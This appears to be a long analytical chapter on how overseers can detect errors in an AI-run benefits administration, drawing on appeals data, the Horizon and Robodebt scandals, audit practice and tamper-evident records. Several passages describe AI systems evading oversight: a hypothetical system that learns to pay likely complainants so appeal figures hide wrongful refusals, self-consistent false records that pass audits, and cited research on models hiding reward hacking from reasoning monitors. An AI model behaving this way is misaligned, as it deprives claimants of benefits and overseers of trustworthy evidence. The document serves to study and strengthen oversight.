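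Suppose a claimants' charity that exaggerates has a 20% chance of being caught, and would lose £50,000 in donations if it were. Its expected loss from exaggerating is £10,000. An overseer can then rule out that the charity is exaggerating for a gain worth less than £10,000 to it, but not for a larger gain.

The cost of appealing works in a similar way. If an appeal takes £100 worth of a claimant's time and a win is worth £2,000, appealing makes financial sense only if she thinks her chance of winning is at least 5%. Her decision to appeal is therefore some evidence that she has a case. But the same cost would deter a claimant who had lost only £80, even if she were sure of winning.

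Complainants are usually biased, though overseers tend to know in which direction. Lupia and McCubbins suggest encouraging competition between groups with opposing interests, since each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) describe research on dissenting judges and explain that a group that complains about everything may be ignored. In their own analysis of elections, alarms from a politician's challengers can be very informative, but only if voters can check the facts with almost no effort. Otherwise the politician can dismiss the alarms as fake, so Cameron and Gordon think fire alarms depend heavily on trusted news outlets and investigative journalists.

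### What appeal figures can hide

The benefits agency normally makes 20,000 wrongful denials a year. If 5% of those claimants appeal, there are 1,000 appeals. If drift raises wrongful denials to 40,000, appeals double to 2,000, and an overseer has a clear warning. But if appealing also becomes harder, perhaps because of a longer form or a shorter deadline, and only 2.5% appeal, there are still 1,000 appeals and the overseer sees no change.

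Some people whom the agency rightly refused will also appeal. Suppose 1% of these 280,000 people do, and an independent tribunal always decides correctly. The overseer then has a second figure to consult, the *reversal rate*, which is the share of appeals that succeed.

| Situation | Appeals by people wrongly refused | Appeals by people rightly refused | Total appeals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
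| No drift | 1,000 | 2,800 | 3,800 | 26% |
| Drift | 2,000 | 2,800 | 4,800 | 42% |
| Drift, and everyone is half as likely to appeal | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,400 | 42% |
| Drift, and only people wrongly refused are half as likely to appeal | 1,000 | 2,800 | 3,800 | 26% |
| No drift, and only people rightly refused are half as likely to appeal | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,400 | 42% |

If a barrier deters everyone equally, drift still raises the reversal rate, though fewer people appeal. However, 2,400 appeals with a 42% reversal rate could also come from an agency that has not drifted but has discouraged weak appeals. And an agency that has drifted can produce the same figures as a sound one if the barrier mainly deters people with good cases. This could easily happen in the late-documents example, because people who struggle to send documents on time may also miss the appeal deadline. To tell these situations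 apart, an overseer would have to find out why people did not appeal.

### Appeals against British disability decisions

Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a long-term disability. A claimant who disputes a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers 3.6 million initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025. Claimants appealed against 7% of these decisions, and tribunals overturned 65% of those that reached a hearing.

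In a well-run system, the large majority of complaints and appeals should prove unfounded, according to the National Audit Office's *Citizen Redress* (2005). PIP clearly fails that test. But the 65% rate can't be applied to all PIP decisions, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to persist through both stages. Hearings overturned only 3% of all decisions. Including those the department changed itself after a challenge, about one initial decision in 14 was revised. The true error rate could be much higher, because most claimants never challenged the decision, or somewhat lower, because some revisions were due to new evidence.

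Reversal rates can also change when the quality of the original decisions has not. In 2019 the department began contacting claimants for more evidence during reconsideration, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The department can also lower the tribunal's overturn rate by conceding strong appeals before the hearing. Suppose 60 of 100 appellants deserve to win. If every case goes to a hearing, the tribunal overturns 60% of the decisions. If the department first concedes 30 of those 60 cases, the tribunal overturns 30 of the remaining 70, or 43%. An overseer therefore needs to count concessions together with defeats. In PIP, the department conceded 37% of appeals against initial decisions made in 2020–21 but 17% of those against decisions made in 2024–25.

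Appeal figures also arrive late. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reported that 99,000 benefit appeals were waiting when tribunals were clearing 22,000 a quarter, a backlog of more than a year's work. DWP's figures come from the computer system it uses to run PIP, but the Ministry of Justice publishes its own statistics on tribunal appeals, which give an overseer a partial check.

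A single appeal can reveal more than the rates if it tests a rule that the agency applies to everyone. In July 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled on what counts as "social support" for PIP claimants who find it hard to deal with other people. DWP had to change its assessments and review earlier claims. Its final report on this work, *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026), covers the period up to November 2025, more than nine years after a lower tribunal decided the same case. In the benefits agency, one claimant who won a ruling about late documents could expose the mistake behind all 20,000 extra denials. Test cases like this could be especially useful against an AI system that applies the same wrong rule in every file.

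### Harms that raise no alarm

People rarely complain about decisions in their favour. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) gives the example of a guilty suspect, who has no reason to point out that the police should have arrested him. If drift led the benefits agency to approve 20,000 ineligible claims rather than refuse 20,000 eligible ones, appeals might not increase.

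This can also affect how officials decide. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows that officials may avoid complaints by giving in to clients' demands, and that an agency may respond by ignoring some legitimate complaints. Overseers can make the imbalance worse. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) examines how one-sided outside information leads to one-sided political control. If a system had become too harsh on late documents and too lenient on undeclared income, an overseer who relied on complaints would probably correct only the harshness.

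Small losses spread over many people are also easy to miss. If the agency underpaid a million claimants by £4 a month, they would lose £48 million a year between them. Each would lose only £48, which many would not notice and which is less than the cost of the appeal described earlier.

Other people never learn that anyone made a decision about them. If a system decided whom to invite to apply for a benefit, the people it left out would have no refusal letter to appeal against. Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, but this only partly solves the problem. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's register entry for software that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare, in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. They asked eight people from the city's staff, its ombudsmen and civil society organisations to map how the system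 worked. The participants identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including that people might be unable to contest wrongful decisions.

### How the Horizon errors came to light

Between 1999 and 2015, courts in the United Kingdom wrongly convicted about 1,000 people because of faulty accounting software in post offices, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). The software, Horizon, made by the technology company Fujitsu, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold.

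If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office generally told the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to make up the difference. If Horizon counted a £5,000 cash delivery twice, for example, the branch would appear to be £5,000 short, and the subpostmaster would have to use Horizon's own records to show that no money was missing.

Subpostmasters complained from the start. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, began questioning shortfalls in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003. The Post Office's helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having the same trouble. Some subpostmasters paid the shortfalls from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could open the next day, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

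The Post Office brought many of these prosecutions itself and used Horizon's data as evidence against the people who said the data was wrong. Courts presumed that computers work correctly unless a defendant gave them reason to doubt it, which few could do. Only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted escaped conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Each conviction made it easier to believe that Horizon was reliable and that others who complained about it were stealing.

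In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters. It could not prove that Horizon was at fault, but people who had thought they were alone learned that others had the same problem, and Bates helped set up a campaign group later that year. A single unexplained shortfall might well be theft, but it is much harder to believe that dozens of people in unconnected branches, most with no criminal record, all started stealing after the same software arrived.

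The Post Office hired forensic accountants in 2012 under pressure from members of Parliament. A year later, their first report described defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office ended their work in 2015.

A proper examination came only after 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which had to disclose documents it had never shown them. These included logs in which Fujitsu's engineers had recorded known errors. A former engineer also testified that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions.

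The lawsuit could easily have collapsed. It depended on outside investors, and City AM reports that most of the £58 million settlement went on legal fees. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that Bates has accused the Post Office of trying to run the victims out of money. If their money had run out before the trial, there might have been no judgment.

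A public inquiry then heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Its chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry also heard that the Post Office had tried to "hush up" the case of Martin Griffiths, a subpostmaster who killed himself in 2013. It paid his widow £140,000 in stages and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. An organisation that settles complaints in secret can deprive other victims of evidence they need.

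The government was the Post Office's only shareholder and could have ordered an independent investigation at any time. Parliament overturned the convictions in bulk only in 2024, after more than ten million people had watched a television drama about the case. The early complaints were often right, but for almost 20 years the people who could have acted on them trusted the records the subpostmasters were disputing.

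### Robodebt and the cases nobody else heard about

Australian tribunals noticed the fault in a scheme known as Robodebt much sooner. From 2015 the welfare agency Centrelink took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with the earnings they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits with no income in the second, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Centrelink would then demand that the person repay benefits they had been entitled to. To challenge the debt, people often had to find payslips from years earlier.

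By 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal were ruling that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and each applied only to the person who had appealed. The government kept the scheme running and did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, where it risked a public defeat. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide.

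That November another claimant, Deanna Amato, won a Federal Court declaration that her debt was unlawful, and the government conceded the case. The next year it promised to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts. An overseer who had read a sample of the tribunal's decisions in 2017 could have found the fault more than two years earlier, without waiting for the number of appeals to rise.

### When the administration answers its own complaints

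Organisations often investigate complaints about themselves. *Insurance Claims Complaints*, an older study of an American insurer, describes how head office sent each complaint back to the field office that had handled the claim. The investigator was usually a supervisor one level above the person whose work was in question. An AI administration might answer complaints with the same model that decided the claims.

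Suppose the benefits agency receives 3,800 complaints before it drifts and upholds the 1,000 that are justified, or 26%. After it drifts, it receives 4,800 complaints, of which 2,000 are justified. The system that answers them makes the same mistake about late documents, so it rejects the 1,000 new justified complaints and still upholds only 1,000, or 21%. By the National Audit Office's test, the agency would seem to have improved.

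The administration could also lower the number of complaints it records by classifying some as enquiries or leaving out those it settles quickly. Human agencies already keep poor records of complaints. Around half of British central government bodies could not tell the National Audit Office how many complaints they had received in either of the previous two years.

More worryingly, an AI system could learn to predict who will complain. Suppose 40,000 people would be wrongly refused benefits, and the system could identify the 2,000 who would appeal. If it paid those 2,000 and refused everyone else, only people with no case would appeal, and the reversal rate would fall to zero while 38,000 people still went without their benefits. This could happen without anyone intending it if developers trained the system to keep complaints low. *Bureaucratic Responses* (Prendergast, 2016) argues that human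 bureaucracies tend to do the opposite and ignore their clients' most credible complaints, which would also make appeals a weaker warning of drift.

Claimants may have their own AI systems to help them write appeals. People who now give up could then appeal, which could make wrongful denials easier to detect. Weak appeals would also be easier to file, so an appeal would be less reliable evidence that the claimant had a case. Independent tribunals would need enough staff to handle many more appeals.

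It would help if complaints went directly to an outside body that kept its own count and answered to the overseer. De Troya and colleagues note that Dutch city councils appoint ombudsmen, and that the city administration has to cooperate with their investigations. An ombudsman could decide a random sample of complaints afresh, including those the administration had rejected or settled. That would have exposed the mistake about late documents. To find the 38,000 people who never complained, the ombudsman would have to contact refused claimants directly, and also look for them through food banks and advice centres in case the administration's list was incomplete.

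## What can inspectors general and national audit offices see?

Auditors can choose which decisions to examine without waiting for a claimant to complain, and in many countries the law requires an agency to show them its files. An inspector general, like the one who checked waiting times in Phoenix, does this from inside an agency. A *supreme audit institution* is a country's national audit office, and usually reports to the legislature. Both could find evidence about an AI administration that it had not chosen to publish, although most of the files they read would still be the administration's own.

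### The right to see records

The journalist Mike Spector recounts that the US Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to put independent watchdogs inside federal agencies. The president appoints the inspectors general of the largest agencies and the Senate confirms them. With some exceptions, such as for national security, the head of an agency can't stop its inspector general from carrying out an audit or investigation. The Act entitles inspectors general to all records available to their agency, and they can also subpoena documents from companies and other outsiders.

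Inspectors general's right to see "all records" has been disputed. In 2010 the FBI began withholding some files from the Justice Department's inspector general on the grounds that other laws protected them. The department's lawyers largely sided with the FBI in 2015, concluding that the inspector general had no automatic right to certain wiretap, grand jury and credit records. The department under review was therefore deciding what its reviewer could read. Congress ended the dispute with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which overrides such restrictions unless a law expressly limits inspectors general. The Act also made it easier for them to match one agency's computer records against another's, so an inspector general could compare a benefits agency's refusals with tax records.

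The national audit office of the United States is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and has nearly 3,000 employees, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. If an agency withholds records, the GAO's head, the comptroller general, can formally demand them and eventually sue, though the White House can block a suit over some kinds of records. When the comptroller general sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for details of his energy task force, a judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. In 2017 Congress reaffirmed the GAO's right to sue and gave it access to a national database of wages and new hires. That database would be useful in an audit of benefits because its information comes from employers and state agencies, not from the office that decides claims.

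The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) agreed on eight principles of independence for audit offices in Mexico in 2007. They include security of tenure for the heads of these offices, unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide what to publish and when, and adequate resources. INTOSAI can't enforce the principles, so an audit office's independence depends on its own country's laws and on whether politicians respect them.

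### Dismissals and appointments

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither.

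Eight of the inspectors general sued. Justice Department lawyers replied that the president could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, which she called "obvious". But she refused to reinstate them, partly because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reported. So even when a president obeys the notice rule, it only delays a dismissal and makes the reasons public.

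Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent regulatory agencies. In June 2026 the Court struck down almost all limits on that power. KIOS's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026) reports that it is unclear how far down the government the ruling reaches. The inspectors general's case resumed in July.

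The offices of the departed inspectors general have less capacity. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to a Partnership for Public Service study described in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) also describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages. An overseer who sees fewer critical reports therefore can't assume that agencies have fewer problems.

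The comptroller general has more protection, with a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. But a president can still try to install an ally when the post falls vacant. In December 2026 a Senate committee voted 8–7 to advance Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office. The GAO had repeatedly found that office's spending freezes unlawful. By law, a ten-member commission recommends at least three candidates, but the White House did not wait for its list. Ueland told senators he would be nonpartisan. In a letter quoted in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, 540 former GAO employees warned that "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss" if one party sees the office's leadership as partisan.

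Some agencies have refused to cooperate with GAO audits, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*. Enforcing a legal right to records can take months or years, and a decision on removal may be needed sooner.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose an audit office wants to know how often the benefits agency wrongly refuses claims. It would use the agency's own material at almost every step of the audit.

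| Step | Where the material comes from |
|---|---|
| Choose the subject | The agency's performance figures, along with complaints and press reports |
| Set the criteria | The law |
| List the decisions | The agency's database |
| Draw a sample | The auditor's random selection from the agency's list |
| Judge each decision | The agency's case files, and sometimes interviews with claimants |
| Explain the errors | The agency's manuals, analyses and staff |
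| Check the draft report | The agency's written comments |
| Follow up | The agency's account of what it has changed, which the auditor may test |

Only the criteria come entirely from elsewhere, but they give auditors a considerable advantage. Unlike the system that runs the agency's own quality check, an auditor who read the law would know that a late payslip is not a refusal to supply one. If the files showed when each payslip arrived, the auditor would find the mistake. (An audit office that used the same AI model to read the files might not.)

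Auditors also rely on tips from staff, and an AI administration would have few human staff to provide them. Auditors could question the AI systems instead, but the answers would also be the administration's own reports about itself.

### Testing the agency's data

American government auditing standards require auditors to assess whether an agency's data are reliable enough for the audit. Auditors commonly do this by tracing records to source documents, comparing them with third parties' records, and testing the computer system's controls.

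An auditor can test a database's accuracy by picking entries and looking for the documents behind them. To test completeness, the auditor picks documents and checks that each has an entry.

After the benefits agency drifts, 40,000 of its 320,000 refusals are wrongful, and half of those involve late documents. A random sample of 400 refusals would contain about 50 wrongful ones, 25 of them involving late documents. Suppose the system entered "payslip not supplied" in the database for these 25 cases and repeated it in the case notes. An auditor who compared the entries with the notes would find they matched every time, and might conclude that the data were accurate.

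Tracing, in which an auditor checks one record against another, is useful when the two have separate origins, such as a form that a claimant filled in and an entry that a clerk typed. If one system wrote both, they can contain the same error and still match. A claimant's original payslips would expose an error in recorded income, provided that someone outside the administration had date-stamped them on arrival.

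The completeness test has a similar weakness. If the system never registered some applications, they may also be missing from the agency's files, just as some veterans were missing from Phoenix's official waiting list. Auditors could instead ask advice centres for copies of applications the centres had helped people send, then look for each one in the database.

Checking records against third parties is more robust. Auditors of company accounts write directly to a client's bank to confirm the client's balance, and benefits auditors can check claimants' earnings with employers. An AI administration can't alter an employer's payroll. But the employer can confirm only what the claimant earned, and usually doesn't know whether she sent her payslip to the agency. The auditor also learns little from the comparison if both records come from the same government database.

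Auditors test system controls by checking who can change a record, whether someone else has to approve the change, and whether the software logs it. Washington's police software logged edits to crime reports, but such a test would have revealed that nobody routinely read the logs. Many controls divide duties between people, so that one clerk enters a payment and another approves it. If copies of one model do both, the auditor may find that every payment was approved and still learn little about whether the payments were right.

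These tests therefore remain useful when AI systems write the records, but mainly where the auditor can reach something the systems did not write.

### What different levels of access can establish

Auditors can also examine the AI system itself. How much they learn depends on their access, which can range from sending it questions to inspecting its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine its outputs.

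| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sending test claims | See how the system treats claims that differ in one detail | Whether it treats real claims the same way |
| Instructions and version history | Find a rule that conflicts with the law and see when it changed | Whether the system follows its instructions |
| Logs of past decisions | Follow the recorded steps behind a refusal | Whether the log is complete and true |
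| Training data and test results | Look for mistakes or gaps the system may have learned from | How far these affect its decisions |
| Weights | Run a copy on the auditor's own computers and repeat past decisions | Whether the copy is the version the agency used |

An auditor could submit 100 pairs of invented claims, identical except that one payslip in each pair arrived a day late. If the system refused the claims with late payslips for failing to supply one, the auditor would have found the fault without opening a real case file. But the auditor would have to think of testing late documents. With the logs, the auditor could instead compare refusals from before and after the drift and look for what had changed.

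Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems they could find with its weights, training data and developer's documentation. Access to the weights lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and run as many tests as they like without the agency seeing them.

Even with this access, an auditor who reruns a past claim on a copy of the model can confirm how the system responds to the recorded inputs, but not whether those inputs are true, which matters for the removal decision. If the record wrongly says that the claimant sent no payslip, the copy will probably refuse the claim too.

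Auditors may not have a clear right to the model's weights either. An agency that rents a model from a company may never hold the weights, so they may not count as records available to the agency. An inspector general could try to subpoena them from the company, which would probably argue that they are trade secrets. A government could avoid the dispute by writing auditors' access into the contract before it hands over the work.

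### What audit offices have done so far

The Netherlands Court of Audit has done some of the most detailed work. In 2022 it examined nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies, looking at who was responsible for them, their models and data, privacy, computer security and ethics. Three met all of its basic requirements. The other six had problems including poor control over performance, possible bias and the risk of unauthorised access.

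The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in 2020 and later updated it. It covers a model's data, development and performance in use, and suggests which documents auditors should request. It deals mainly with models that perform a defined task, such as choosing which tax returns to inspect. An AI administration that drafts letters, weighs evidence and writes its own files would be much harder to audit this way.

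More recent audits have mostly examined how agencies manage AI. Australia's national auditor reported in February 2025 that the tax office had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of the AI models it was using. The GAO reported in July 2025 that 11 American agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Both counts came from the agencies' own inventories, and in 2023 the GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it checked.

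There is good reason to worry about a system when its assessment is missing, but a completed assessment is only weak evidence that the system's decisions are correct. Auditors would have to decide real claims again to find out whether the benefits agency had drifted.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Auditors with excellent access can still report falsely. In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors visited factories to measure pollution in their smoke and wastewater, but many of their reported readings were wrong. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reform (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

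Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

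The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in Gujarat. The researchers left 240 in the ordinary system and changed four things for the other 233. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the probability of these *back-checks* but not when they would happen. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

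Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found 19% in that range. This clustering of the auditors' readings just under the limit resembles the pile-up of ambulance response times at eight minutes.

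Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Some of the gap could be because plants knew when the auditor was coming and ran more cleanly that day. But this would not easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, or why audits cost less than taking the measurements would have.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

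The plants also cut their average pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, almost entirely because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over a limit, but it often closed plants more than ten times over, cut off their power, or threatened to do so. Better information changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on it.

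Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Back-checks alone would deter little if auditors still relied on plants to rehire them, and auditors with a guaranteed fee could skip the measurements if nobody checked.

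The results cover only two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. About 30% of plants in each group failed to submit an audit in a typical year. Still, the state government adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues.

Salaried auditors in a national audit office don't need the agency they audit to rehire them, so they have less reason to be lenient than Gujarat's auditors did. The Gujarat experiment is more relevant to private firms that a ministry might hire to audit its AI systems, particularly if the ministry or the systems' supplier chooses the auditor. It is also relevant to inspectors general who could lose their jobs over an unwelcome report.

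Back-checks could be valuable even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an auditor judges a sample of the benefits agency's refusals from the case files. A second team then contacts some of the same claimants, collects their payslips and letters, and decides their claims again. The administration doesn't know in advance which cases the second team will choose. The overseer could use the disagreements to estimate how often the files mislead a careful reader.

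## Can records written by automated systems be trusted as evidence?

Even with back-checks, an overseer will have to accept most of the administration's files without verifying them. Those files can be wrong from the start, even if engineers make them very hard to alter and the law requires agencies to keep them.

Archivists judge a record by four properties. A record has *authenticity* if it is what it claims to be, such as a note that a particular system wrote on a particular date. It has *reliability* if its content was true when written, and *integrity* if nobody has altered it since. It has *completeness* if nothing is missing from the record or from the set it belongs to. ISO 15489, the international standard for managing records, treats completeness as part of integrity, but they are separate here because a file can lose a page without anyone altering the pages that remain.

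Suppose a claimant's payslip reaches the benefits agency on 9 March, before the deadline. Her file could still fail in any of these ways:

| Property | A possible failure | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The system wrote a note dated 12 March in June, after she complained | A time stamp from an outside body |
| Reliability | The file says "no payslip supplied" | Her proof of delivery |
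| Integrity | Someone changes "received 9 March" to "received 19 March" | A copy made before the change |
| Completeness | The note of her phone call is missing | Her phone bill |

*Provenance*, the documented history of a record, mainly helps with authenticity and integrity. For an AI system's decision, it would include the model version, its instructions, the documents it received and any later changes to the file. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, note that digital systems do not automatically produce the records that accountability requires, or store them in a form nobody can alter. They regard both as matters of design, so a government can require them when it buys a system.

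### Linking records so that changes show

A *hash function* turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a *hash chain*, the fingerprint of each record depends on its own text and on the fingerprint of the record before it:

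hₙ = H(textₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Here is a chain of three records, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

| Record | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim received, 3 March | none | 7c2e |
| 2 | Payslip received, 9 March | 7c2e | a914 |
| 3 | Claim refused, 12 March | a914 | 3bd0 |

If someone later changes the date in record 2 to 19 March, anyone who recalculates its fingerprint will get a different result, say 51f8, which doesn't match the a914 stored in record 3. Deleting record 2 also leaves a trace, because record 3 then stores a fingerprint that matches no remaining record. This check won't reveal that record 3 was deleted, though, because no later record stores its fingerprint.

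An agency that holds the whole chain can also repair it. After changing record 2, it could put that record's new fingerprint, 51f8, into record 3 and recalculate record 3's fingerprint, perhaps getting c06b. The chain would then be consistent again, and a computer could quickly do the same for a million records. The protection therefore works only if someone outside the agency has kept record 3's original fingerprint, 3bd0. Checking the chain against that one fingerprint would reveal a change to any of the three records, including the deletion of the last.

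The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records in this way in 1991. A company they founded began printing a fingerprint in The New York Times in 1995, because nobody could alter every copy of the newspaper.

An agency can rewrite fewer decisions without being caught if it hands over fingerprints more often. At 1,000,000 decisions a year, it can rewrite up to about 83,000 recent decisions if it hands over a fingerprint monthly, but only about 114 if it does so hourly.

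An *append-only public log* lets many outsiders check the records. Several web browsers rely on such logs to check the certificates that identify websites. The operator calculates a new fingerprint from each pair of the records' fingerprints and repeats this until only one is left, which it publishes. To prove that a log of 1,000,000 decisions contains a particular decision, the operator needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints, from which a claimant can recalculate the published fingerprint. The operator can also prove that today's log includes everything in yesterday's.

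The records can stay confidential if the agency adds a random number to each one before calculating its fingerprint, so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing. A dishonest operator could still show auditors one log and claimants another. To catch this, outsiders have to compare the fingerprints they received.

### False entries and missing events

If record 2 had said "no payslip supplied" from the start, the chain would have protected that false statement just as well. After the benefits agency drifts, its systems could write a wrong entry in all 20,000 extra denials, and every fingerprint would match. If a system never registered a payslip, the chain would contain no record of it and no gap to show that one was missing.

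Receipts can expose some omissions. Suppose the agency has to send each claimant the fingerprint of the entry it makes when her document arrives. If that entry later disappears from the log, she can prove it once existed. If she never gets a receipt, she knows something has gone wrong, but she can't prove she sent anything. To prove that, she needs a record from someone else, such as a courier or an outside office that date-stamps documents before the AI systems see them.

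Better records can also make an administration easier to manipulate. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that controls its AI systems with fixed criteria, logs and reviews, then hands them to a successor with worse intentions. The successor can learn which decisions pass review and pursue its aims within those limits. Once the checks deter blatant violations, this risk can grow if decisions become both easier to audit and more standardised. The argument is theoretical and concerns politicians who abuse the system, but developers who tuned an administration to pass file reviews might unintentionally create a similar problem.

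### Did the stated reasons produce the decision?

AI systems can write out their reasoning as they work, or explain a decision afterwards, but these explanations may not describe what actually produced the decision, even if a log preserves every word. The UAE's control tower is supposed to log agents' "thoughts" as well as their actions. An overseer might treat such explanations as the best evidence of why a claim failed, but somebody has to check them, as with any other record.

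In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the calculations inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which it had not used. This need not involve deception, since a model can learn to do sums in one way and learn to explain them from what people have written.

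Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested explanations on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, and a quiz is quite different from a benefits claim. Still, the results are a good reason not to rule out a factor just because the explanation omits it.

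Written reasoning can still be very useful. In August 2025, the evaluation organisation METR found that when a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always revealed that the model had used it. OpenAI researchers reported that December that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning usually caught more misbehaviour than one that saw only its actions and answers. But in another OpenAI study from 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A ministry might get a similar result if it rewarded its systems for explanations that reviewers approved of.

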